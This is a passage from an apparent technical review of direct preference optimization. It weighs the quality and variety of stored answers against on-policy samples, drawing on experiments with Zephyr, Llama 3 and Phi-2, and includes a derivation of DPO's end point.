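Stored answers differ from a model's own in both quality and variety. To separate the effects of the two, Sun and colleagues had Llama 3 answer the same prompts. Its answers were better than the stored ones but less varied. Training the original Zephyr on Llama 3's answers gave a gain of 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 from the stored answers. After a first round of training on stored answers, Llama 3's answers gave a gain of 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 from stored answers.

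Pan and colleagues instead varied the quality of the preferred and rejected answers, using a model with 8 billion parameters and a reward model to grade the answers. When the rejected answers were the worst ones, improving the preferred answers from low quality to the best raised the length-corrected win rate from 25.8% to 36.5% on UltraFeedback prompts. When the preferred answers were the best ones, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the quality of the rejected answers changed. Widening the gap in reward helped little by itself, as more than tripling it with identical preferred answers raised the win rate by 0.8 points.

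Their theory gives a reason for the importance of preferred answers. If the preferred and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, unlimited DPO training ends at

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Changing the distribution of rejected answers, $\pi_l$, has little effect if the change affects only outputs that are rare in the distribution of preferred answers, $\pi_w$. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that frequent high-quality responses strengthen DPO's learning signal. The formula also shows that the end point can be extreme. With $\beta=0.1$, an output twice as common among preferred answers as among rejected ones has its weight multiplied by 1,024.

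If the preferred answers are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh random samples from the current policy, DPO with a small $\beta$ nearly reduces to imitating the preferred answers. The gradient of a policy's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, so the updates that lower the probability of rejected answers largely cancel. In the experiment, this version of DPO scored 37.6% and plain imitation scored 35.8%.

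Yet Pan and colleagues also found that making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred answers were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% gave no further gain. They describe the added samples as rejected answers, and the average quality of the preferred answers did not change. The source of a rejected answer may therefore matter more than how bad it is, which fits the earlier argument that a negative gradient works best on mistakes the model still makes.

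The quality of the preferred answers can't be all that matters, because the original Zephyr learned less from Llama 3's better answers than from the more varied stored ones. Pan and colleagues did not vary diversity separately, and they started with a much stronger model, so both sets of results may hold.

### The case for on-policy sampling

Advocates of on-policy sampling can reply that Sun and colleagues did not compare fresh samples with old ones. The stored answers came from other sources and were often better than anything a weak model would write. Zephyr may have gained from them because they contained information its own samples lacked, which would not mean that fresh samples are harmful. Kim and colleagues' theory predicts such failures, since on-policy DPO converges quickly only if the first batch covers the good outputs well enough.

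Training on freshly sampled answers worked better than reusing fixed data when the fixed data came from the starting model itself. In the chat experiment of Kim and colleagues, on-policy DPO outscored DPO trained only on the first batch, without an extra loss of general ability. The two models averaged 70.2% and 70.4% on six other benchmarks. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, the best two-round results for both Llama 3 and Zephyr came from runs that ended with a round on the model's own answers.

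Training on Llama 3's answers partly tests whether a model's own samples have value beyond their quality. The original Zephyr gained about as much from Llama 3's answers as from its own (5.4 points against 5.6). After a round of training on stored answers, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers and 8.6 from Llama 3's, although Llama 3 had the higher win rate by then. This favours on-policy data in the second stage. But without the length correction, both runs had a win rate of 37%, and the comparison covers only one model.

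A cleaner experiment would collect answers to the same prompts from the current model, an earlier version of it and a different model, and match the three sets for quality and variety before training the current model on each. If it still improved most from its own answers, freshness would matter apart from quality and variety. A second experiment could give Phi-2 many more candidates per prompt. If it then learned from its own best answers, the problem was that its good answers were rare. Otherwise, its samples either contained no good answers or could not provide the kind of variety it needed.
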